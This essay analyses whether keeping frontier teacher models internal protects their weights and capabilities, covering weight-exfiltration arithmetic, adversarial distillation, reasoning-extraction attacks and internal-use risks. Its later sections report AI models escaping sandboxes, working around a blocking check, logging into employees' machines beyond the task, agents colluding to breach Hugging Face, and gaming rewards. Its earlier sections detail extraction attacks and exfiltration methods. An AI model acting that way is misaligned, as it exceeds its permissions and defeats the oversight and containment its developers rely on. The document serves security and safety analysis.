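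RAND puts more emphasis on who can copy the weights, and how, than on the number of sites. It sets no maximum number of sites, and even SL4 allows several protected ones. From SL3 upwards, even authorised staff should use software that lets them work with the model without reading the weights directly. At most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limits on output, at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

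The experts largely agreed on the two lowest security levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Their views on the strongest attackers ranged from thinking SL3 would be enough to thinking no system could hinder them much.

### Why a withheld model is easier to isolate

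At SL5, RAND would keep weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use". RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that serving a model at that level would need further research. A withheld model could therefore be protected more strictly than a served one, but only if its developer also isolates it from most of its own staff.

Serving a model conflicts with isolating its weights, because isolation limits how much data can leave the site. As an example for SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected site in a year should total no more than 5% of the size of the weights. A student with 200 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so its site could send out 10 gigabytes a year, or about 2.5 billion tokens at roughly four bytes of text per token. If a service that produces 100 billion tokens a day divides the work evenly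 among 200 sites, each site will reach its yearly limit in five days.

A 2-trillion-parameter teacher would have a limit of 100 gigabytes a year, or about 68 million tokens a day. That might be enough for a small group of staff, but 10 trillion tokens of training text for a student would take up about 40 terabytes, which would take 400 years to send out under the limit. The developer could avoid this by training the student inside the same protected area, which RAND allows to be as large as a data centre, and sending out only the finished student.

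The 5% figure is tentative. RAND asks for more research on where to set the limit, and its experts disagreed about whether such limits can work without badly hurting legitimate use.

RAND's more recent *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives a more optimistic view of the highest level, SL5. It presents a design for sites that developers could build with proven technology, using devices that let data flow in only one direction and mathematically verified components. The sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so the design doesn't remove the conflict between strict isolation and a mass-market service.

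Developers' own promises can be much less specific. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI promised to keep investing in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and wrote that it shared such weights only with Microsoft, its technology partner. "Unreleased" seems to mean weights that OpenAI had not published, since it went on to explain that outsiders could use its most capable models without receiving the weights. The promise therefore covers both served and withheld models, and the quoted passage doesn't limit the number of sites for either.

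The statement is also three years old, so it is poor evidence of how OpenAI protects its weights today. To treat withheld models differently, a commitment would need separate rules for them, such as fewer hosts or a lower cap on how many people have access.

### How long a thief needs to copy the weights

A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out. If a model has N parameters at p bytes each and the thief can send r bytes per second without attracting attention, the copying time in days is:

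days = Np / 86,400r

If each parameter takes up one byte, copying a 2-trillion-parameter teacher model at one megabyte per second takes about 23 days, and copying a 200-billion-parameter student takes about 2.3 days. A mixture-of-experts model takes as long to copy as any other model of the same total size.

The longer a thief takes to copy the weights, the more chances the developer has to notice the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed probability of detection each day. If that probability is 10%, the thief's chance of copying the whole model undetected is 9% for the teacher and 78% for the student.

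The teacher's larger file size adds to the protection from having fewer sites. Suppose each site has an independent 0.1% chance per year of a break-in, which may not end in theft. A student model at 200 sites then has a 14.5% chance of being stolen in a year, while a teacher at five sites has about a 0.04% chance, more than 300 times lower. Most of that difference comes from the number of sites, and the rest from the size of the file.

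Compression makes the gap between the two copying times less certain. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will copy only four bits per parameter, which would halve both times. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress a model much further, because a thief can accept a slow and costly process to restore it afterwards. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model about sixteenfold with little loss of quality. Their tests suggest larger models may compress better, but they did not show that a very large model would still work well after such compression. If the teacher could be compressed twice as much as the student, it would take five times as long to copy as the student, instead of ten.

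RAND warns that even a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities, so a thief may still gain something valuable if the developer stops the theft halfway.

Public traffic also helps to hide a theft. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the defender's main advantages are that the weights are large and that what a model computes and sends out is fairly predictable. The attacker's main advantage is that customers expect to make an enormous number of requests, so a lot of data normally leaves the servers every day. A withheld model sends out much less, so unusual transfers should stand out more.

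The size of the weights protects a model less as small models improve. RAND notes that limits on output may stop working if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities. Better distillation makes this more likely, because it puts more of the teacher's ability into a file that a thief can copy in a tenth of the time.

### What a stolen student is worth

As with any stolen model, a thief who has the student's weights escapes the developer's controls. The thief can run the student on far fewer GPUs than the teacher would need, and could also fine-tune it or sell access to it.

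A thief could also distill the stolen student into a new model by training that model to match the student's output probabilities, which most products don't reveal. The new model would probably not be much more capable than the student, so the developer would keep whatever lead its withheld teacher has over the student.

The size of that lead determines how much confinement reduces the developer's expected loss. Suppose the developer would lose 100 units if the teacher were stolen, and any model on public servers has an 18% chance of being stolen each year. If the developer sells access to the teacher, it expects to lose about 18 units a year. If it keeps the teacher at five sites and sells the student instead, it expects to lose 0.5 units from the teacher plus 18% of the student's value. With a student worth 20 units, the total is about 4, less than a quarter of the original loss. With a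 student worth 80, the total is about 15, so confinement removes only about a sixth of the loss.

DeepSeek's results suggest that stealing a smaller model could be enough for some uses. Its 32-billion-parameter student model came close enough to R1 in maths, science and programming that a thief who wanted a model for those subjects would have little reason to steal R1's much larger file. The smallest student models would be much less tempting.

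The danger a stolen model poses to the public depends on what it can do, whether or not its developer has a better one. A thief with the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, could use its cybersecurity abilities without OpenAI's safeguards, even if OpenAI had a stronger model that remained secure.

### Thefts that confinement doesn't prevent

A capable state may still steal a model that exists at only a few sites. RAND distinguishes an attacker with two zero-days from one with fifty, because the second can defeat several layers of software defences one after another. It therefore asks for four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

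Weights can still be stolen from machines that are disconnected from the internet. RAND cites a security company's count of 17 families of malware that reached disconnected machines through USB devices over 15 years. One expert told its researchers that classified networks that were supposed to be isolated made unintended connections about 300 times a year. A developer's own government might not need to hack anything, since it could use its legal powers or force to enter the building. Keeping the weights at only a few sites could even help an attacker with that kind of power, who would know exactly where to go.

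Insiders are a separate problem because they already have permission to enter. An attacker can bribe or threaten an employee, or get an accomplice hired. Closing public serving sites removes the insiders at those sites, but not a researcher who works with the teacher every day. Stricter limits on copying help more, since they can stop one person from leaving with the whole file. Colleagues can also help by noticing warning signs. According to a US Department of Defense report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data.

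A thief may also prefer the training methods to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Limits on data leaving a server can't stop an engineer from describing an idea at a conference. The experts they consulted rated routes that go through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs.

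These methods can be very valuable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that was a year behind and stole the missing methods could reach the same performance with about a third of the compute. It would still have to pay for the training run, unlike a thief who had the weights. Stolen methods are most useful to a company or state that already has many chips, which could use them to train models better than the one whose weights it failed to steal.

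The main defence against this is to limit how many people know a complete method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and recommend stricter forms at each higher level of security. At the top levels, it could mean separate facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A developer can withhold its teacher model from customers without changing how its researchers work, but protecting its methods from the strongest attackers would require such changes.

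## What outsiders can copy through a served model

Even if a developer keeps its weights perfectly secure, a rival can copy much of what the served model can do by sending it a large number of questions and fine-tuning its own model on the answers. The developer's contract usually forbids this practice, known as adversarial distillation. OpenAI's service agreement, for example, generally bars customers from using outputs to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. But distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters reporters note in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

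The quality of the copy depends partly on how many outputs the rival can get and how much computing power it has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share information on such attempts. DeepSeek used about 4.3 billion tokens of text to distill R1 into smaller models. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, that many output tokens would cost only about $172,000, plus the cost of the questions and any hidden reasoning the customer is billed for. Collecting that many outputs before the developer notices is harder than paying for them.

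### What the visible answers teach

Developers such as OpenAI hide a model's reasoning trace, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Customers see the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and whatever the model does with outside tools.

A small model can learn a lot from the text that a served model shows its users. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) reports training Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Before the training, Qwen3-4B completed 7% of the tasks in AppWorld, a test of operating simulated apps. Afterward, it completed 48%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, it went from 3% to 28%.

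They also used an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, to see which part of the data mattered. Training on the teacher's actions alone raised the small student's AppWorld score from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%, a larger gain. The student was weak to begin with, and a rival that already has a strong model would probably gain less.

*Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November 2026, examines how much more a student model learns when it also sees its teacher's hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI trained students from the same pretrained model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. Some students learned only from the content customers normally see, while others also had the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI then compared how well they did on cybersecurity tests.

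*OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, from the Spanish news site OKdiario, reports that after fine-tuning, the students with the exact traces usually did better than those trained on visible content. It also reports that after further reinforcement learning, the students with the exact traces led only when they could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and did worse with less. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills.

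That is a reasonable reading, but the advantage is narrower than the company's emphasis on hidden reasoning suggests. A rival that can run its own reinforcement learning seems to lose little by seeing only summaries, except on problems where it can use a great deal of computation. The study also used visible content as its baseline, so it measured what the traces add. It did not measure how much a rival can learn without them, which Kopiczko and colleagues' results suggest is a lot.

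### How well developers protect hidden reasoning

OpenAI also tested whether attackers could extract the traces. It had six AI models attack its own models and adapt their attempts to the responses. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
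| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If each successful attack yields one trace, a rival would need about 1.5 million attacks at a success rate of 54%, or 400 million at 0.2%, to collect 800,000 traces, roughly the number of samples DeepSeek used. Collecting 1,000, which has been enough for some researchers to fine-tune a capable model, would take 500,000 attacks at 0.2% or about 110,000 at 0.9%. The new safeguards would make bulk collection impractical, but a patient rival might still get a small set if OpenAI didn't notice.

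These are the company's own tests, and automated attackers can miss weaknesses that people find. In the summer of 2026, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning through the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the attacks stopped working after the researchers told the companies about them.

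OpenAI now trains its models to refuse to reveal their reasoning and runs classifiers that check requests for extraction attempts and outputs for leaks. The service also ties each reasoning trace to the conversation that produced it, and older models with weaker protections can no longer read these traces.

None of this hides the answers, which customers pay to see. Developers have tried rewording a model's output to make it less useful for training, but rivals who adapt their methods can recover much of the lost training value. To stop someone from collecting answers, a developer mostly has to find and close the accounts involved. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation, and says the pace rose markedly over the summer.

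Spreading extraction requests across many accounts keeps the volume from each one low. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI logged 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. That is an average of about four requests each, so a typical account would not have stood out by volume. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but was unsure whether a single group was behind all of it. OpenAI did not say how many of the attempts succeeded.

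Anthropic has reported larger totals. In February it accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. It later said that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. A company can only count the campaigns it detects, so its bans and estimated reductions don't show how much a careful rival still collects.

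### When an API gave away part of the weights

Distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights, but researchers once recovered some of a commercial model's weights through its API, the interface other companies' software uses to send it requests. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues reported recovering the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

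The final layer turns a list of internal numbers into a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wg

Here g is the list of h internal numbers, W is the final layer's table of weights, and z is the list of logits. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. All the lists of logits therefore lie in a space of only h dimensions, however varied the prompts. With enough of these lists, the researchers could work out h and then W, apart from a change of coordinates that leaves the outputs the same.

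Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to restrict the combination of settings and probabilities that had made the attack cheap. The attack did not recover the other layers, so it never produced a working copy of a model. It also required access to the model's outputs, which nobody outside the company has for a withheld teacher.

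### The disputes over Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight language model so far, and it beat several American flagship models on programming tests. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he also accused the company of switching between access methods to avoid detection. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation.

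*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some industry experts doubted whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot presented K3. That is very little time to train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, but it could be enough to fine-tune one that was nearly finished. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models. In February, Anthropic had already accused it of generating more than 3.4 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts.

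The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which a significant share of K3's answers identified the model as Claude. This is some evidence of distillation, but a model could also learn to answer this way from the many Claude answers that people have posted on the web.

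The findings of a study published in August are harder to explain that way, because they concern text that customers don't normally see. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that, for certain prompts, K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and one from the American company Thinking Machines showed no such similarity to Opus. The researchers warned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

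Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand. If so, part of K3's strength may have come from computing power that the US government thought it had kept from Chinese companies. Copying and independent training could both have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each did.

The second dispute concerns OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on Astra to train their latest models. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* names these as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017. DeepSeek launched its model on 17 October, 44 days after OpenAI began selling Astra.

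The sources are anonymous, none of the three companies had confirmed the claim, and no one has published server logs or training data to support it. IBTimes UK says that, according to the same reporting, Anthropic's tighter protections pushed the Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If that is right, a rival that loses access to one strong model can turn to another.

### What a withheld teacher keeps back

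This gives a developer a reason to sell only a student model, since outsiders can then copy only what the student learned from its teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists as one limit on distillation that leading companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.

The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, supports the argument. If a rival's only contact with the teacher is through the student, no processing of the student's answers can give the rival more information about the teacher than the student holds. But the inequality doesn't limit how capable the rival's model can become, because the rival also has its own data, chips and reinforcement learning.

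The protection from serving only a student model can be estimated with two ratios. Suppose the student scores s times its teacher's score on some test, and a rival's copy scores r times the score of the model it learned from. The rival's copy would then reach r times the teacher's score if the teacher is served, and rs times if only the student is. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 91% as high as R1 in competition maths. If r is also 91%, a rival would reach about 83% of R1's score by copying that student, compared with 91% by copying R1 directly. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored only 36% as high as R1, so a rival copying it would reach about 33%.

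Keeping the teacher internal therefore gives strong protection only where the served student performs poorly, and it works best for abilities the student lacks altogether. If the teacher can prove theorems that the student can't, a rival can't learn how by querying the student, however many questions it asks. The protection is much weaker for abilities the student has in part, especially when the rival can use a program to check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

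A smaller model trained to imitate a stronger one can expose much of the stronger model's ability to outsiders. Epoch AI notes that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The gap is wider on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where GPT-5.4 scores 156.1 and GPT-5.4 mini 148.7. If OpenAI had sold only the mini version, it would have held back about seven points of capability on that index. But Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released two months before GPT-5.4 mini, scored 148.2, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reached 149.9 three weeks after the mini model's release. Rivals would therefore have had little to learn from the mini model, and customers would have had little reason to pay for it. The margins of error on these scores overlap, so the ranking of the mini model, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 is uncertain.

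A developer can also weaken the protection it gets from keeping its strongest model internal by publishing that model's work. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and anyone can train on them. But they show only finished results, not the failed attempts behind them, and 722 documents is a small amount of training data.

Offering the teacher to a few partners gives outsiders less opportunity to copy it than selling it to everyone. A rival who gained access to one partner's account and could take a million tokens a day unnoticed would need almost 12 years to collect as much text as DeepSeek used. The same rival could collect a thousand samples of the average length in DeepSeek's set in less than a week. Strict limits on each partner's use can therefore prevent broad copying, but they help less against someone who wants a single skill.

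The developer also depends on the safeguards of whoever hosts the model. When OpenAI described the July campaign on 30 September, its next step was to give partner-hosted versions the same protections as its own tools, so the protections were not yet equal. A teacher model also loses the protection of being internal once it goes on general sale. If The Information's sources are right, rivals used Astra's answers to build a new product within weeks.

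### How long withholding can preserve a lead

Rivals would keep improving even if they could copy nothing. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, and eight points behind on its index. The estimate in months is rough because it depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI compares eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The estimate also covers only models that the public can use. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, open-weight models are about six months behind the model its staff use.

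The lag combines imitation with independent progress, and withholding a model can slow only the imitation. Let I be the time a rival would need to match a new model without copying it, D the time it needs once it can copy it, and w the time the developer withholds it, all in months. The developer's lead is then roughly:

lead = min(I, w + D)

The table assumes that copying takes four months.

| Time to match it without copying | Sold at once | Withheld for 3 months | Withheld for 6 months | Never sold |
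|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 months | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |

Withholding the model gains the developer no time in the first row and up to eight months in the last. A four-month lag is consistent with all three rows, because they are identical when the developer sells the model immediately. Choosing between the rows requires knowing how much rivals depend on copying.

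Epoch AI tried to estimate how much training on the leaders' outputs, known as distillation, helps companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. These companies can also reproduce the leaders' methods or invent better ones, but only inventing better methods could put them ahead. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably reduces the compute they need severalfold for broad abilities, and by more for narrow ones. It doubts that this makes up for a tenfold disadvantage. It calls the evidence patchy. One of its better examples is the open model Olmo 3, where a method that combined distillation with other techniques gave a sixfold reduction in training tokens, so sixfold is only an upper limit on the effect of distillation itself.

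A rival with a fixed supply of chips would still need about 13 months to achieve a threefold saving by itself, if better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023. It would need less time if it was also buying chips, as the leading Chinese developers are. This makes the first row of the table unlikely for companies that rely heavily on distillation and suggests that withholding could gain several months against them.

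Rivals can learn that a capability is possible even if the company that developed it withholds the model. Epoch AI points out that several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months. None of them needed the original model's weights. A company that announces what its withheld model has proved or discovered also shows rivals what is possible.

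Competition limits the gain further. If another company starts selling an equally strong model c months after the first developer finishes its own, rivals can copy that one, so the lead can't exceed c + D. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI started selling their flagship models eight days apart, and the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. If either company had withheld its model while the other sold, it would have delayed rivals by about a week. Both would have had to withhold their models to delay rivals longer.

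## How internal use exposes the strongest models

When a developer withholds its teacher model from customers, only staff and internal software use it, and some of them need far more access than a customer would get.

### What a withheld model does inside the company

Agents do much of the work. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The table shows the main internal uses and the access each one needs.

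| Work | Who or what uses the model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training data for students | Data teams and automated software | Answers, or the probability of each token |
| Reinforcement learning | Engineers and the training software | The weights, plus tools for practice tasks |
| Evaluations | The company's testers and some outsiders | The model with some safeguards off, often with tools |
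| Coding | Engineers and their agents | Private code and internal systems |
| Research | Researchers and their agents | Experiments, results, chips and sometimes weights |
| Supervising other models | Training and monitoring software | Records of what the other models do |

Among internal uses, only reinforcement learning and some research need the weights themselves. For the others, staff can send requests to a replica and get outputs back, much as customers do.

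In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and software scores the attempts and adjusts the weights. These steps often run on different machines, so the software has to keep sending new weights to the replicas that attempt the tasks. If a model takes up two terabytes and the software updates each of 50 replicas 1,000 times, it moves 100,000 terabytes around the cluster. An extra two-terabyte transfer would be harder to notice there than at a site that loads its weights once and then only answers requests. The software also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different stages of training, and a late checkpoint may be almost as valuable as the finished model.

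Some evaluators come from outside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four organisations access to internal resources, including checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, says that one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. A checkpoint is much less exposed when evaluators run it on OpenAI's machines than when they receive the file.

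Staff also use models before they are finished. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic described Claude Mythos as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and reported that staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's bottleneck has moved from writing code to human review. This pressures the company to review less carefully or to have models do the reviewing too.

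Models have also begun to supervise each other's training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model trained with significant supervision from other models. A supervising model needs access to much of what happens during training and may also need permission to stop a run.

### How many replicas internal work needs

The case for withholding a model assumes that the company can keep its weights in a few places. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform. If each agent generates 50 tokens per second and one replica produces 5,000 per second for all its users together, the platform needs:

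30,000 × 50 / 5,000 = 300 replicas

Both rates are illustrative. At the speeds that Erdil's estimates imply for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, the total would be about 120 to 440 replicas. The platform would produce about 130 billion tokens a day, so it would have about as many replicas as a large public service.

Some, and perhaps many, of these agents use models that Anthropic also sells, and agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish. If a third of the agents used a withheld model and generated tokens half the time, 50 replicas would be enough.

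Even 300 replicas could fit in one large data centre. They would need 30,000 GPUs at 100 each, which is Erdil's estimate for GPT-4. In the copy-count model, the risk of theft depends on the number of separate sites, so a company can use an AI model heavily at one site and still keep that part of the risk low. It would lose some of this advantage if it also had to run the model at the sites that serve its customers.

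Keeping the number of users low is much harder. If each of the 30,000 agents completed ten tasks a day, a fault that appears in one task out of 100,000 would appear three times a day. A company that tests a model on a few thousand tasks could easily miss such a fault, then encounter it on the first day of ordinary use.

### Staff, contractors and experimental software

Withholding a model doesn't stop theft by insiders who already work with its weights. An engineer who loads a checkpoint to investigate a failed training run may be able to copy it. Contractors who maintain the machines and anyone who takes over an employee's account may have similar opportunities.

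Experimental software adds to this risk. Researchers often write a program for one experiment, run it for a few days and move on. The program may run with all the permissions of the person who started it, save checkpoints in a convenient folder, or include outside code that nobody has checked. Software for customers usually goes through more review because a fault in it would interrupt a paid service.

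OpenAI's response to the July attack on Hugging Face suggests it had found weaknesses of this kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account keeps even when it doesn't need them. Both changes give an intruder or a dishonest employee fewer ways to move between systems.

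The best-known incidents of 2026 involved model behaviour, and none began with an employee stealing weights. This is weak evidence that such thefts don't happen, because a company may never notice a careful theft and has good reasons not to announce one. Most evidence on insiders still comes from other industries, as in the cases RAND collected.

### Agents with permission to reach the weights

An agent may be able to reach the weights without breaking into anything. If a researcher lets an agent start training runs from the researcher's account, the agent may also be able to read the checkpoints those runs produce. The company's logs would show this as authorised access from the researcher's account.

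OpenAI acknowledges in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi, that research agents may have opportunities to obtain credentials or model weights. An agent with both could in principle run a copy of a model outside the company's monitoring.

The card also describes how an agent could do damage without moving the weights. It could alter evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data, add vulnerabilities to research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. Each of these actions might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. If it got past automated checks and human reviewers, it could make later models less safe.

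A withheld teacher model has an unusually direct influence on the products a company sells, because the student models train on its outputs. Researchers can filter those outputs for obvious problems, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest that some traits could still get through, mainly when the teacher and student share the same starting weights.

Restricting what a model is permitted to do is the most direct way to limit this risk. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which internal uses they prohibit, with examples such as letting a model change its own weights, deploy code without human approval, or access GPU clusters. A complete ban on GPU cluster access would rule out much of the research companies want agents to do. A developer could instead let an agent propose a training run, have separate software start it, and give the agent the results but no read access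 to the checkpoints.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model exceeding its task. After an internal model had misbehaved, OpenAI replayed some of its tasks with a new monitoring system. In one case the system missed, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began logging into the same employee's other machines. It also tried, without a good reason, to access other employees' machines, but failed. OpenAI judged the behaviour low severity. The access controls between employees worked, but nothing stopped the model from using its own user's permissions for something the user hadn't asked for.

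### Models used before their safeguards are finished

A model can also harm outsiders while its weights stay inside the developer's systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend. Testers may also switch off safeguards to find out what the model could do without them. The least restrained version of a model is therefore likely to be one that only the developer runs.

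Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. Mills reports that more capable models get better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety measures if this raises their score. Developers usually contain such a model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to cut it off from other systems. A model that is good at finding security flaws may also be good at finding flaws in its sandbox.

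Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies could plausibly be using advanced models internally with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but that there was no public evidence for or against this. The incidents of 2026 provided some public evidence.

### The incidents of 2026

All four of these cases arose from research, testing or training inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Date | Internal work | Models involved | Outcome |
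|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | Research evaluation at OpenAI | An unreleased long-horizon model | The model posted its work publicly, and OpenAI paused internal access |
| From April, disclosed 30 July | Security evaluations at Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Breaches of three organisations |
| 11 to 13 July | Security evaluation at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | A breach of Hugging Face, and a two-week pause in some training |
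| 20 September | Training at OpenAI | An unreleased research model | Limited internet access, and a pause until 1 October |

OpenAI built the long-horizon model to work by itself for very long periods. The company gave it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the model followed the challenge's instructions, which were to submit entries on the public code-sharing site GitHub. The model took about an hour to find a way out of its sandbox.

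OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it. OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same challenge. The improvement had reached a rival's model without anyone copying weights. It applied only to a public exercise, but the same model working on OpenAI's own training methods could have revealed something much more valuable.

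In a separate task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions and deliberately worked around a check that had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added monitoring that covers the whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access. As of 20 July, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the new safeguards for several weeks.

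The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI published that account. The attack came from a different kind of internal work, a test of how well agents could exploit security flaws. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them.

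Fortune (2026) reports that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that another model, which OpenAI has neither released nor named, played a key role. Sol had gone on general sale two days before the attack began, so Mills is only partly right to attribute the attack to unreleased models. OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed model.

The breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July also involved a mix of public and non-public models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Opus 4.7 was available to outsiders, Mythos 5 was restricted and may not yet have been released when the tests began, and the remaining model was internal. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

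On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI used a network configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes what appears to be the same incident, in which an agent reached a public chatbot and a leak followed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

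The accounts of these four cases don't report that anyone took a model's weights. Each case involved at least one unreleased model, but two also involved released models, so keeping a model off the market did not make these failures possible. In all four cases, capable models had access to tools and were weakly contained.

The list is probably incomplete. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and it doesn't establish how serious the other incidents were or which models they involved.

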